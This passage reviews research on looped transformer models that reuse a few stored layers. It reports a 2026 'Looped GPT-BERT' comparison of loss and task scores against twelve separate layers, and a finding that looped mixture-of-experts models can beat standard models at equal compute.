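*Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) compared small models that ran four stored layers one, three, six or 12 times with models that had 12 separate layers. Running the four layers more often lowered the training loss without changing the number of parameters. The benefit therefore came from a closer fit to the training data, which is the opposite of how sharing should help under the generalisation argument. The looped models kept or improved several grammar and reading scores. They were mostly weaker on another task, although four layers run six times scored 28.7 in one setting, against 22.9 for the 12 separate layers.

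Both reviews note an exception at equal computation for mixture-of-experts models, which have many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Looped versions of these models have beaten standard models with the same pre-training compute. They have also done so with the same number of parameters, by using narrower layers and more experts. In that case, looping freed parameters for use elsewhere in the model and did not reduce their total.
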